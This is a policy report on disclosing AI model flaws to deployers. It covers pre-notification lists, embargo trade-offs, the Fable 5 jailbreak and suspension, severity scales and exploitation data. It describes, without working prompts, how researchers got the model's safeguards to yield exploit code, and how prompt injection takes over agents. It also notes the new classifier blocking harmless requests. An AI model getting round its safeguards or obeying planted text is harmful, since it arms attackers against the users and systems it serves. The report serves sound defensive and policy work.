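# Private early warning or public advisory: telling deployers about flaws in AI models

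## What a pre-notification list is, and why AI models raise the question

A pre-notification list is a fixed group of organisations that learn of a flaw in a product before the public does. The product's maintainers tell the group in confidence, usually once they have a fix, so that members can prepare their own systems. Linux distributors share such a list, and the Xen project, whose software lets one physical server run many virtual ones, keeps what it calls a predisclosure list. These lists are part of the wider practice of coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately so that someone can fix it before it becomes public on an agreed date.

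Developers of AI models now face the same choice. OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors train models that cloud platforms, banks and small app makers build into their own services, and outside researchers regularly find ways round the safeguards on those models. Anyone who knows of such a flaw can first warn a few large deployers, meaning any organisations that offer or use the model in their own services. That may protect many people before attackers learn of the flaw. But it leaves all other deployers uninformed, and each additional person who knows about the flaw could leak it. When is a private warning worth these risks, and who should get it?

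*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common form for reporting AI problems, defines a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. The definition is deliberately broad. A model can give an answer that its developer has forbidden even if the software around it has no faulty code. Such a flaw in the trained model itself is called a model weakness, and it is the kind that fits the customs of software disclosure least well.

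### One flaw from discovery to repair

Suppose there is a flaw in a program that firms install on their own servers to run AI models. A large cloud platform and a small app maker both use the program, but only the cloud platform is on the maintainers' pre-notification list.

On day 0 a researcher finds that the program can show one customer's conversations to another, and she reports this privately. The maintainers reply on day 1. The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, advises replying within a day or two. By day 4 the maintainers have reproduced the fault and agreed with the researcher to keep it secret until day 30, a period called the embargo. They write and test the fix in private, because an attacker watching a public test can work out what the change is for.

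The fix is ready on day 20, and the maintainers write to the list, describing the flaw, naming the affected versions and giving the publication date. Engineers at the cloud platform test the fix on their own machines and report anything it breaks. OpenSSF allows one to thirty working days for this stage, depending on how serious the flaw is and how hard the fix is to install.

On day 30 the maintainers release the fix and a public advisory, a notice that describes the flaw, who is affected and what to do. The cloud platform installs the fix the same day. By day 31 attackers have compared the old code with the new and written an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. OpenSSF estimates that leaving the technical details out of the advisory would have delayed them by a few days at most. The app maker's only engineer reads the advisory late, has other work, and installs the fix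 on day 40.

FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, measures exposure from the discovery of a vulnerability until nobody can exploit it any longer (*Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*, 2020). By that measure, the cloud platform was exposed for 30 days and the app maker for 40. It is fair to count the days before day 30, even though no attacker was using the flaw then, because nobody could have known that at the time. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has brokered disclosures since 1988, points out that if one person can find a vulnerability, so can somebody else. This is called independent rediscovery, and it can happen without a leak.

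### Three ways to tell, and who gains from each

The maintainers could instead have told everyone on day 1, or kept the flaw between themselves and the researcher until the fix was ready and then published without a list. Suppose the fix takes until day 20 in every case, the cloud platform needs three days to test and install it unless it has had a head start, and the app maker needs ten.

| Choice | Public learns | Cloud platform installs fix | App maker installs fix | Days open to attack after publication (platform / app maker) |
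|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell everyone now | day 1 | day 23 | day 30 | 22 / 29 |
| Tell a list first | day 30 | day 30 | day 40 | 0 / 10 |
| Tell only the developer until the fix is ready | day 20 | day 23 | day 30 | 3 / 10 |

Immediate publication looks worst in the last column, and CERT/CC warns that announcing a problem before there is a remedy can give attackers the advantage until one arrives. But the column doesn't account for deployers who switch the program off on day 1, as soon as they learn of the flaw. A hospital might do this, though a firm whose whole product runs on the program probably could not. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* gives two further reasons people offer for full disclosure: other researchers can confirm the finding, and customers can press a slow supplier to act. Such pressure has been needed before, since OpenSSF recalls that many suppliers left their users exposed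 when they had no deadline. Secrecy also protects hardly anyone once attackers are widely using a flaw.

A list helps the cloud platform and its customers most, since the customers could not have installed the fix themselves. OpenSSF justifies embargoed notice as a way to protect users whose systems a provider controls, not as a favour to prominent clients. The app maker installs the fix ten days later than it would have without a list, because the list stage delayed publication by ten days. If nobody rediscovers the flaw in that time and no member leaks it, the delay does the app maker no harm, because it faces ten days of public attack either way. If either happens, the app maker may be attacked during the delay that gave the cloud platform its head start. Much of the argument over pre-notification is about how likely that is. OpenSSF thinks that projects without a significant circle of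 vendors probably need no list, and it cites the experience of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, with leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent admission rules.

Telling only the developer treats all deployers alike in principle, although those that act faster are still protected sooner. In a worse variant, the developer never publishes the flaw. CERT/CC notes that some vendors prefer this to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press, and that evidence on the results is scarce because the flaws stay hidden. A vendor may also take a middle course and warn all its own customers but nobody else, which CERT/CC says may be enough if there are few users and the vendor reaches all of them. Another middle course is to disclose that the flaw exists but withhold the technical details.

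### From the developer to the end user

In the invented case the maintainers dealt with their deployers directly. An AI model often reaches its users through more companies. Anthropic trains the Claude models and offers them on its own site, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to them through their cloud platforms. A business deployer such as Cursor, which makes a code editor, builds Claude into its product, and a programmer at a bank may use that editor without dealing with Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues found that developers want a flaw report to name the version of the model and how the reporter accessed it, because they need both details to repair the fault.

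Each party in this chain has a different reason to want a warning. Only the developer can change the model. The cloud platform serves many businesses and may be able to suspend a feature for all of them. The business deployer decides which data and tools the model can reach, so it is often the only party that knows how much harm a successful attack would do. End users can stop giving the service confidential material. The roles also overlap. In June 2026, for example, researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, found a way around the safeguards of the newly released Claude Fable 5.

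That finding reached the US government, which on 12 June imposed export controls barring foreign nationals from the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Businesses that had built on Fable 5 lost access whether or not the finding affected them. The seriousness of the finding is still disputed. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes a security specialist, Katie Moussouris, who had seen Amazon's findings and judged that the prompts supported defensive work. Anthropic said the problem was that the industry had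 no agreed way to rate such a finding and governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

Developers may also need to warn one another. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that AI failures may carry over between models, so a technique found on one company's model may work on its rivals'. Longpre and colleagues found that those who receive reports do not pass them on by default, which leaves the finder to notify each company separately. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found that 36% of the 264 AI vendors they surveyed offer no channel for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, want an independent clearing house to notify all affected laboratories and the relevant government bodies simultaneously, under a short embargo. The Frontier Model Forum, an association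 of leading AI companies, already has an agreement under which its members share such information, but banks and small app makers are not party to it.

### Software bugs, jailbreaks and prompt injections

The software bugs that security lists handle are mistakes in code, which engineers can usually reproduce, trace to particular lines and correct. A fix, in the strict sense, is a change that removes the flaw and that every user can install. A mitigation is a weaker measure that makes the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful but leaves it in place. Software advisories also include mitigations, often as a stopgap until a fix is ready.

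A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives answers its safeguards should block. There may be no line of code to correct, and even confirming the flaw takes judgement, since models make mistakes anyway. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) draws a comparison with a spam filter, where one missed email is weak evidence of a flaw but an easily repeated way past the filter is worth reporting. The developer can retrain the model or adjust a safety classifier, a separate, smaller model that screens requests and answers and blocks harmful ones. Anthropic changed its classifier after Amazon's finding. It says the new one stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and that probably no model can be made resistant to every jailbreak. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a technique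 the highest score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, so publishing a jailbreak can by itself raise its severity rating.

Prompt injection is text planted in material that a model reads, which the model then obeys as if its user had written it. The user is typically the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is trying to get around the safeguards. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem to SQL injection, a database bug in which a stranger's data runs as a command. Programmers fixed that bug by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model doesn't separate them, because it receives everything as a single stream of text from which it predicts what comes next. David C concludes that prompt injection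 may never be fully mitigated, and advises system builders to limit what a model can do while it handles text from outsiders. Most of that work falls to deployers, so they have a stronger claim to be warned about prompt injection flaws than about many jailbreaks.

### Where the model runs

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, so one change reaches everybody. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Deployers of a hosted model often have nothing to install, which weakens the case for warning them early, but they may still need to be told afterwards. Cattell and colleagues point out that users cannot see which version of such a model they are using, and that the problem can no longer be reproduced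 after the fix. Without a notice, a deployer may never learn that it had reason to search its records for an attack.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The developer can publish a better version but cannot recall the old one, and a classifier on the developer's servers doesn't protect copies running elsewhere. Many people also retrain their copies for their own purposes. In May, after the same US centre had evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the disclosure newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) argued that disclosure programmes now have to account for such uncontrolled variants. No list could include everyone who holds a copy, and some holders may be attackers.

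The first question is who could act on an early warning, because a recipient who cannot act can still leak it. The second is whether the head start justifies keeping everyone else waiting. Two recent software flaws, one with an early warning and one without, offer some evidence on this. If the head start is justified, someone has to choose the members of the list, set the length of the embargo and prepare for a leak. Model weaknesses that have no fix need separate treatment, since an embargo normally ends when the fix is ready. Finally, the public advisory has to reach all the deployers who received no early warning.

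## Finding out who can act on a private warning

Before sending a private warning, it makes sense to ask what each recipient could do with it. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* gives the rules for a mailing list shared by the companies and volunteers who package Linux for others. As a condition of using the list, anyone about to report a flaw must first consider the distributors who will read the report and "what reasonable action they may take within the embargo period". Members are expected to point out reports that give them nothing to act on. Openwall prefers reporters to send low-severity flaws straight to a public list.

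The rules also limit what a member may do with a warning. During the embargo, it may write a fix, test other people's fixes and look for the same mistake in related software. It may not ship the fix to its customers early, even without explaining what the change is for. It may change its own most essential systems only in rare and extreme cases, and then in a way that gives away as little as possible. The warning therefore lets a distributor have a tested fix ready to release on the day of publication. A distributor that needs months to prepare gains little, because embargoes on this list last at most 14 days.

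### Four kinds of flaw

For AI systems, the answer to Openwall's question depends mostly on who can change the part that fails. Flaws fall roughly into four kinds.

| Kind of flaw | Who can act | What they can do before publication | What a private warning buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the software that runs the model | The maintainers, and every deployer that runs its own copy | Test the fix and prepare to install it | Fewer days open to attack after publication |
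| Jailbreak of a hosted model | The developer, and rival developers if the technique works on their models | Retrain the safety classifier | Time to block the technique before it spreads; for deployers, time to prepare for side effects |
| Flaw that deployers can blunt, such as prompt injection | Each deployer | Filter what the model reads, take tools away from it, switch off a feature | Some protection while the underlying flaw remains |
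| Weakness that nobody can remove | Nobody completely | Rely on the model less and watch for misuse | Some extra caution, but no fix to wait for |

Bugs in the software that runs a model are ordinary software flaws, and the Linux rules fit them well. The maintainers of vLLM, a program for running models, already keep a pre-notification list for such bugs. A business that rents access to a hosted model has no copy of the program, so a warning about a bug in it should go to whoever operates the servers.

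Deployers can do more about prompt injection. Suppose a firm has an assistant that reads incoming email and can also send messages. If the firm learns that a certain kind of planted text reliably takes over the model, it can make the assistant ask a person before sending anything, or stop it from sending messages at all. Either change takes effect at once and reveals little to outsiders, since firms restrict their assistants for many reasons. Both changes make the assistant less useful, and the deployer is better placed than the developer to judge whether that is acceptable.

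Models also vary greatly in how vulnerable they are before any warning. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the safety start-up Gray Swan tested how often planted instructions took over a model within 15 attacks. They succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Users of the Nvidia model hardly need a private warning to know that they should restrict it, but users of the Google model might gain more from one because they would not already know about a technique that beat its defences. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. A deployer warned about these passages could at least try to filter them out.

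Jailbreaks are harder to classify. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows of it, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They report that Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. If Google is right, many jailbreaks are weaknesses that nobody can remove, at least within any realistic embargo. Both views may be partly true, since a developer can often block one technique within weeks while the model remains generally susceptible to jailbreaks.

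### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Fable 5 case of June 2026 shows how little deployers can do about a jailbreak of a hosted model, and how much one can still harm them. Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gave only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so the additional safeguards on Fable 5 mattered a great deal.

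Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. It calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets requests through this margin, narrow harmful if it unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them.

Amazon's researchers used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon told Anthropic first. Then, on the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called officials in the US administration. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed sources, reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon would say only that governments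 often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further explanation. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

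The government's case comes mostly from unnamed sources. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) records that the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner". One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An administration official said that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, even partial access to Mythos's abilities was serious.

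Anthropic disputed this the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The statement did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic described on 30 June after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. By then it had also run the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

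That comparison comes from Anthropic, and the officials who spoke to Axios gave no technical detail to counter it. Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who defended the prompts, had received Amazon's findings from Anthropic. Even by Anthropic's account, the safeguards failed to block something they should have blocked. In July the company listed exploit development among the activities that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop. The list may not match the June settings exactly, but it makes Anthropic's description of the finding as routine defensive work look a little generous. The bypass was a flaw either way, and the disagreement was over its severity.

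Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained the new classifier. Only Anthropic has reported that the classifier's success rate is over 99% and that the remaining answers would be too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. According to the Miami Herald, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. His post confirms that the government reviewed the model, but not that the success rate is over 99%.

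There is some outside evidence on Anthropic's broader claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that Gleave heads, combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the attacks produced 448 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 249 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI published the result on 29 July, after the new classifier was in place. Its method could not rule out that new techniques would work, and it did not test the narrow kind of bypass that Amazon reported. According to CNAS, Anthropic had disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute found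 a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July, but customers who bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait a little longer. When the new classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained about Fable 5's restrictions even before the suspension. The new classifier tightened those restrictions. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users also found basic biology questions blocked.

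### What an earlier warning would have let deployers do

None of these accounts describes a private warning to deployers. Anthropic announced the suspension publicly on the Friday evening and apologised to its customers for the disruption. A business that had built Fable 5 into its product in the previous three days probably learned of the jailbreak and the loss of service at about the same time.

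If Anthropic had warned its larger customers at 1 p.m., nine hours before users lost access, those customers could have done almost nothing about the jailbreak. The maker of a code editor might have refused security-related requests from its own users, but an attacker could have opened an account with Anthropic instead. Anthropic also didn't need deployers to look for past misuse, because it keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

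Deployers could have done much more about the suspension. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a deployer with a few hours' notice could have switched its product to Opus 4.8, checked that it still worked, saved long-running jobs and told its customers. A message that access to Fable 5 might end that night would have been enough, without any details of Amazon's technique, and a leak would have given attackers very little.

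Anthropic had reasons to hesitate, however, because it was still contesting the order and a warning would have alarmed customers needlessly if the shutdown never came. Warning only a few large customers would also have favoured them over small ones without a security reason, since there was no technique to keep secret. A general notice to everyone seems better in such a case. A deployer with a second model ready would have needed the notice less, and arranging one in advance is probably more reliable than depending on a warning.

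The new classifier raised a smaller version of the same question. Anthropic described it publicly on 30 June, one day before customers could use it. With a week's private access, a deployer could have run its ordinary coding requests through the classifier and counted how many it blocked. But someone with early access might also have looked for ways past it. Anthropic had to weigh that against keeping offline a model that customers were waiting for.

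### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), the common measure that the Fable 5 dispute had lacked. It was developing the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one before.

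Four scores determine the level:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. A score of zero ends the assessment, and the finding is CJS-0.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker who already has the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
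- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level, which they may then raise but not lower. For example, they may raise it if no mitigation is likely soon, which would apply to many weaknesses that nobody can remove. They may also raise it if the model has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is unreliable.

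Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let someone use a model to find Log4Shell at that time, before any other tool could, would have given a large capability gain. The same jailbreak would give none today, because every scanner already detects the vulnerability. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the rating changes because attackers now have other ways to get the same result.

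Applying the scale to Amazon's finding would have shown where the two sides disagreed. If Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do the same, the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0, however easy the technique was to use. Officials who thought the jailbreak opened up part of Mythos's abilities would have scored the gain above zero, and the other three scores would then have counted. Someone would still have had to decide who was right, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers currently grade jailbreaks of their own models and have an incentive to play them down.

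The discoverability score matters most for private warnings, because a leak can raise it as much as a publication can. Suppose a developer learns of a jailbreak in confidence, rates it medium and briefs forty deployers. If one of them leaks it, the score goes up and the jailbreak might now be rated high, although the model has not changed.

Giving a zero for confidentiality also means assuming that nobody else will find the technique independently. That assumption would have been doubtful for Fable 5. CNAS writes that researchers at several companies besides Amazon reportedly jailbroke the model within days of its release, and Anthropic called Amazon's technique relatively simple. The other companies may not have used the same method. But a developer that treats a jailbreak as less urgent because it is secret may respond slowly during the period when secrecy was supposed to give it time for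 a fix.

Anthropic does not seem to have revised the scale since July, and was still calling it an early draft in late November. That month the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a member, published version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. It covers attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards, according to Kumari in *Explained*. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores from zero to three that closely match Anthropic's four, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic was involved in the framework. The Forum asked for comments by 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

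One difference may matter for disclosure. According to Tom's Hardware, a technique gets the Forum's lowest discovery score if finding it requires a lot of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure, so the score is closer to a measure of how soon somebody else might find the technique. If the final version keeps this criterion, a developer could not lower the score merely by keeping an easily found technique secret.

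### Governments, rival developers and likely targets

After the suspension, Anthropic promised that when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, it will investigate quickly and notify the appropriate government counterparts. It also promised to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. The promise does not extend to deployers. Anthropic did not define "significant", but it proposes to use the severity scale to decide how it responds to jailbreaks, so the scale may also come to determine which ones count as significant.

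A government can do more with such a warning than most recipients. CNAS proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for reproducing reported jailbreaks, testing them on other companies' models and authorising their publication. If a jailbreak makes cyberattacks easier, officials could also help to strengthen the systems that attackers are likely to target. Operators of those systems could act on a warning that attacks were about to become easier, even if they had never used the model. But a government can also take the model away from everyone, as the Fable 5 order showed, so telling officials about a jailbreak may affect deployers more than attackers.

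Rival developers can also act if the same technique works on their models. *The AI Security Landscape* lists six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's sharing arrangement: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is not among them, although its Grok 4.5 was the weakest model in FAR.AI's test. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

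Confidentiality agreements can also keep a warning from developers who could use it. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets anyone submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, and allows researchers to tell other affected companies. Under its programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, researchers need Anthropic's express consent to disclose a finding, even after the company has fixed the problem. It is unclear whether they may tell another company whose model has the same weakness.

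## Weighing a private warning against immediate publication

The simple model below illustrates when a private warning is worth the delay it causes for everyone else. It does not come from a published source, and its numbers are hypothetical.

### A model of the trade

Time is measured from the day the developer has a fix or mitigation ready for deployers to install. The developer can publish that day, or it can warn the deployers on its list and publish after an embargo.

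| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Share of users served by listed deployers | 0.7 |
| T | Days a listed deployer needs to protect its users | 3 |
| d | Length of the embargo in days | 7 |
| a | Harm per day once attackers know of the flaw, with no user protected | 1 |
| b | Expected harm per day of embargo from independent rediscovery | 0.02 |
| n | Number of members on the list | 20 |
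| p | Chance that any one member leaks during the embargo | 0.5% |
| P | Chance that at least one member leaks, 1 − (1 − p)^n | 9.5% |

Because a is 1, the model counts harm in days of full exposure.

If the developer publishes at once, attackers and listed deployers learn of the flaw at the same time. The listed deployers need T days to prepare, and their users suffer harm of a·s·T in the meantime. A private warning avoids that harm because those deployers finish preparing before publication.

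The embargo brings risks of its own. On each of its d days an attacker may find the flaw independently, which costs b on average. A member may also leak the warning. A leak on the first day gives attackers the whole embargo to work with and a leak on the last day gives them almost none of it, so on average they get d/2 days. The expected harm from leaks is therefore P·a·d/2. A private warning lowers total harm when

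a·s·T > d(b + P·a/2)

The formula assumes that the embargo lasts at least T days, since otherwise the listed deployers would not be ready. It also assumes that a leak is equally likely on any day and that nobody notices it. If the developer did notice, it could publish immediately and reduce the loss. Unlisted deployers are assumed to need the same time after publication whichever choice the developer makes, so their delay appears on neither side. Finally, the formula assumes that a leak or a rediscovery exposes every user until the embargo ends, which slightly overstates the risk of private warnings. A cloud platform allowed to protect its customers during the embargo would remove many of them from danger after three days, although the Linux distributors' list forbids this in most cases.

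With the example values, the warning avoids harm of 2.1 and adds harm of about 0.47, so it is clearly worth giving. The answer changes as the list grows, the embargo lengthens or the flaw becomes easier to find.

| Case | Chance of a leak | Harm avoided | Harm added | Does the warning pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 members, 7 days, b = 0.02 | 9.5% | 2.1 | 0.47 | Yes |
| 100 members, 7 days, b = 0.02 | 39% | 2.1 | 1.5 | Yes, by less |
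| 100 members, 14 days, b = 0.02 | 39% | 2.1 | 3.0 | No |
| 20 members, 7 days, b = 0.3 | 9.5% | 2.1 | 2.4 | No |

With 20 members, the embargo could last about 31 days before its harm exceeded its benefit. With 100 members, the limit is between nine and ten days. The estimate for 100 members and 14 days probably understates the warning's harm, because it keeps p at 0.5% even though each member has to keep the secret for twice as long. If p doubled to 1%, the added harm would be 4.7.

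The value of p is a guess. Some embargoes have leaked, but estimating the leak rate also requires knowing how many warnings stayed secret.

The value b = 0.02 can be read as a 2% chance that attackers are already using the flaw on an average day of the embargo. On that reading b is a fixed fraction of a, so a cancels out of the formula, and a severe flaw doesn't by itself justify a private warning. Severity increases the expected harm from either choice, and the decision depends on whether attackers are more likely to arrive just after publication or during the embargo. Once they are known to have arrived, b is as large as a, and a seven-day embargo adds at least 7 units of harm to prevent 2.1. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* accordingly gives discovery by adversaries as a reason to publish early.

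### Who pays for the head start

Total harm falls in the first case because 70% of users are customers of listed deployers. Each of them avoids three days of exposure and takes on extra risk worth 0.47 days. Customers of unlisted deployers are worse off, because they take on the same extra risk without avoiding any exposure.

An unlisted deployer can still gain from a private warning, because list members may find faults in the fix while they test it, and a fix that breaks nothing is quicker to install. In the example, if their testing lets an unlisted deployer finish even half a day sooner after publication, its customers are slightly better off.

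The other way is through a listed platform. If a small app maker rents a complete model service from a listed cloud company, the cloud company's engineers can protect the app along with everything else on the platform. The app's users then belong in s, even if the app maker never hears of the flaw. This doesn't work if the app maker rents bare servers and installs its own copy of the faulty program, because the platform cannot normally update that copy.

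The formula also gives every user equal weight. A developer that expects attackers to concentrate on hospitals or banks should read s as the share of the likely harm that falls on customers of listed deployers, which may differ greatly from their share of users. A developer that cares about fairness might reject a private warning that lowers total harm but increases the harm to people who had no say in it. Whether that is fair is a separate question, but the formula can be used to estimate the extra harm to those people.

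### How soon attackers arrive

In the model, attackers strike on the day of publication. If they needed three days to write an exploit, the listed deployers would have installed the fix by then anyway, and a private warning would save nothing.

*State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, covers the 495 flaws the company added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities between January and June. It measures time from the day each flaw's record appeared in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

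| First evidence of attack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year after | 148 | 30% |

In more than 60% of these cases, a deployer that installed the fix within a month did so before the first recorded attack, without any private warning. A warning could have helped against attacks that began on publication day or in the few days after it. It could have done harm only where attackers were already active before publication, because the embargo would have given them more time. The 23% combines attacks from before publication with attacks on the day itself, so we cannot tell from the figures how often each happened.

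The median time from publication to the first evidence of attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, but the number of flaws attacked within 31 days barely changed. It was 196 and 194 in the comparison figures for 2024 and 2025, and roughly 200 in early 2026. Over the same six months, the number of published records rose 45%, and VulnCheck added only 1.4 flaws to its list of exploited flaws for every 100 records published. Most flaws are never known to be attacked, so a private warning list is useful mainly for the few that attackers would hurry to exploit. Averages are a poor guide to a single flaw such as React2Shell or Copy Fail.

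Patrick Garrity, who wrote the VulnCheck reports, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that the reality is more complex than the CVE date suggests, because some flaws come to light elsewhere. The share attacked on or before publication day shows no clear trend. It was 23.6% in 2024, almost 29% in 2025 and 23.4% in the first half of 2026.

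Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives figures that look much more alarming. The median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to the list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, a US government agency, fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025. The mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5. CISA's list is much more selective than VulnCheck's. Of 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use against its decoy machines in early 2026, CISA had listed only 12. The two companies' medians differ so widely because they describe different flaws. Both companies also sell services that help customers react faster. Still, a three-day head start could plainly matter for the flaws CISA lists. CISA recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days, which makes T = 3 a demanding but reasonable figure for a well-staffed deployer.

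VulnCheck counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the half-year. The affected products include Ollama, which runs models on a user's own machine, and LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different models. Attackers who broke into Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, installed cryptocurrency miners and collected login credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Claude.

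AI tools may also raise b, since two people who run similar models over the same code may well find the same bug. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws with AI. According to VulnCheck, only 126 of them had become published CVE records, so many of the rest may be real flaws that a competing tool could also find. Attack records show no surge so far. Of 1,061 published flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, attackers are known to have used 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. But those figures end in June 2026, and evidence of attacks often surfaces long after a flaw is published.

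### How soon everyone else catches up

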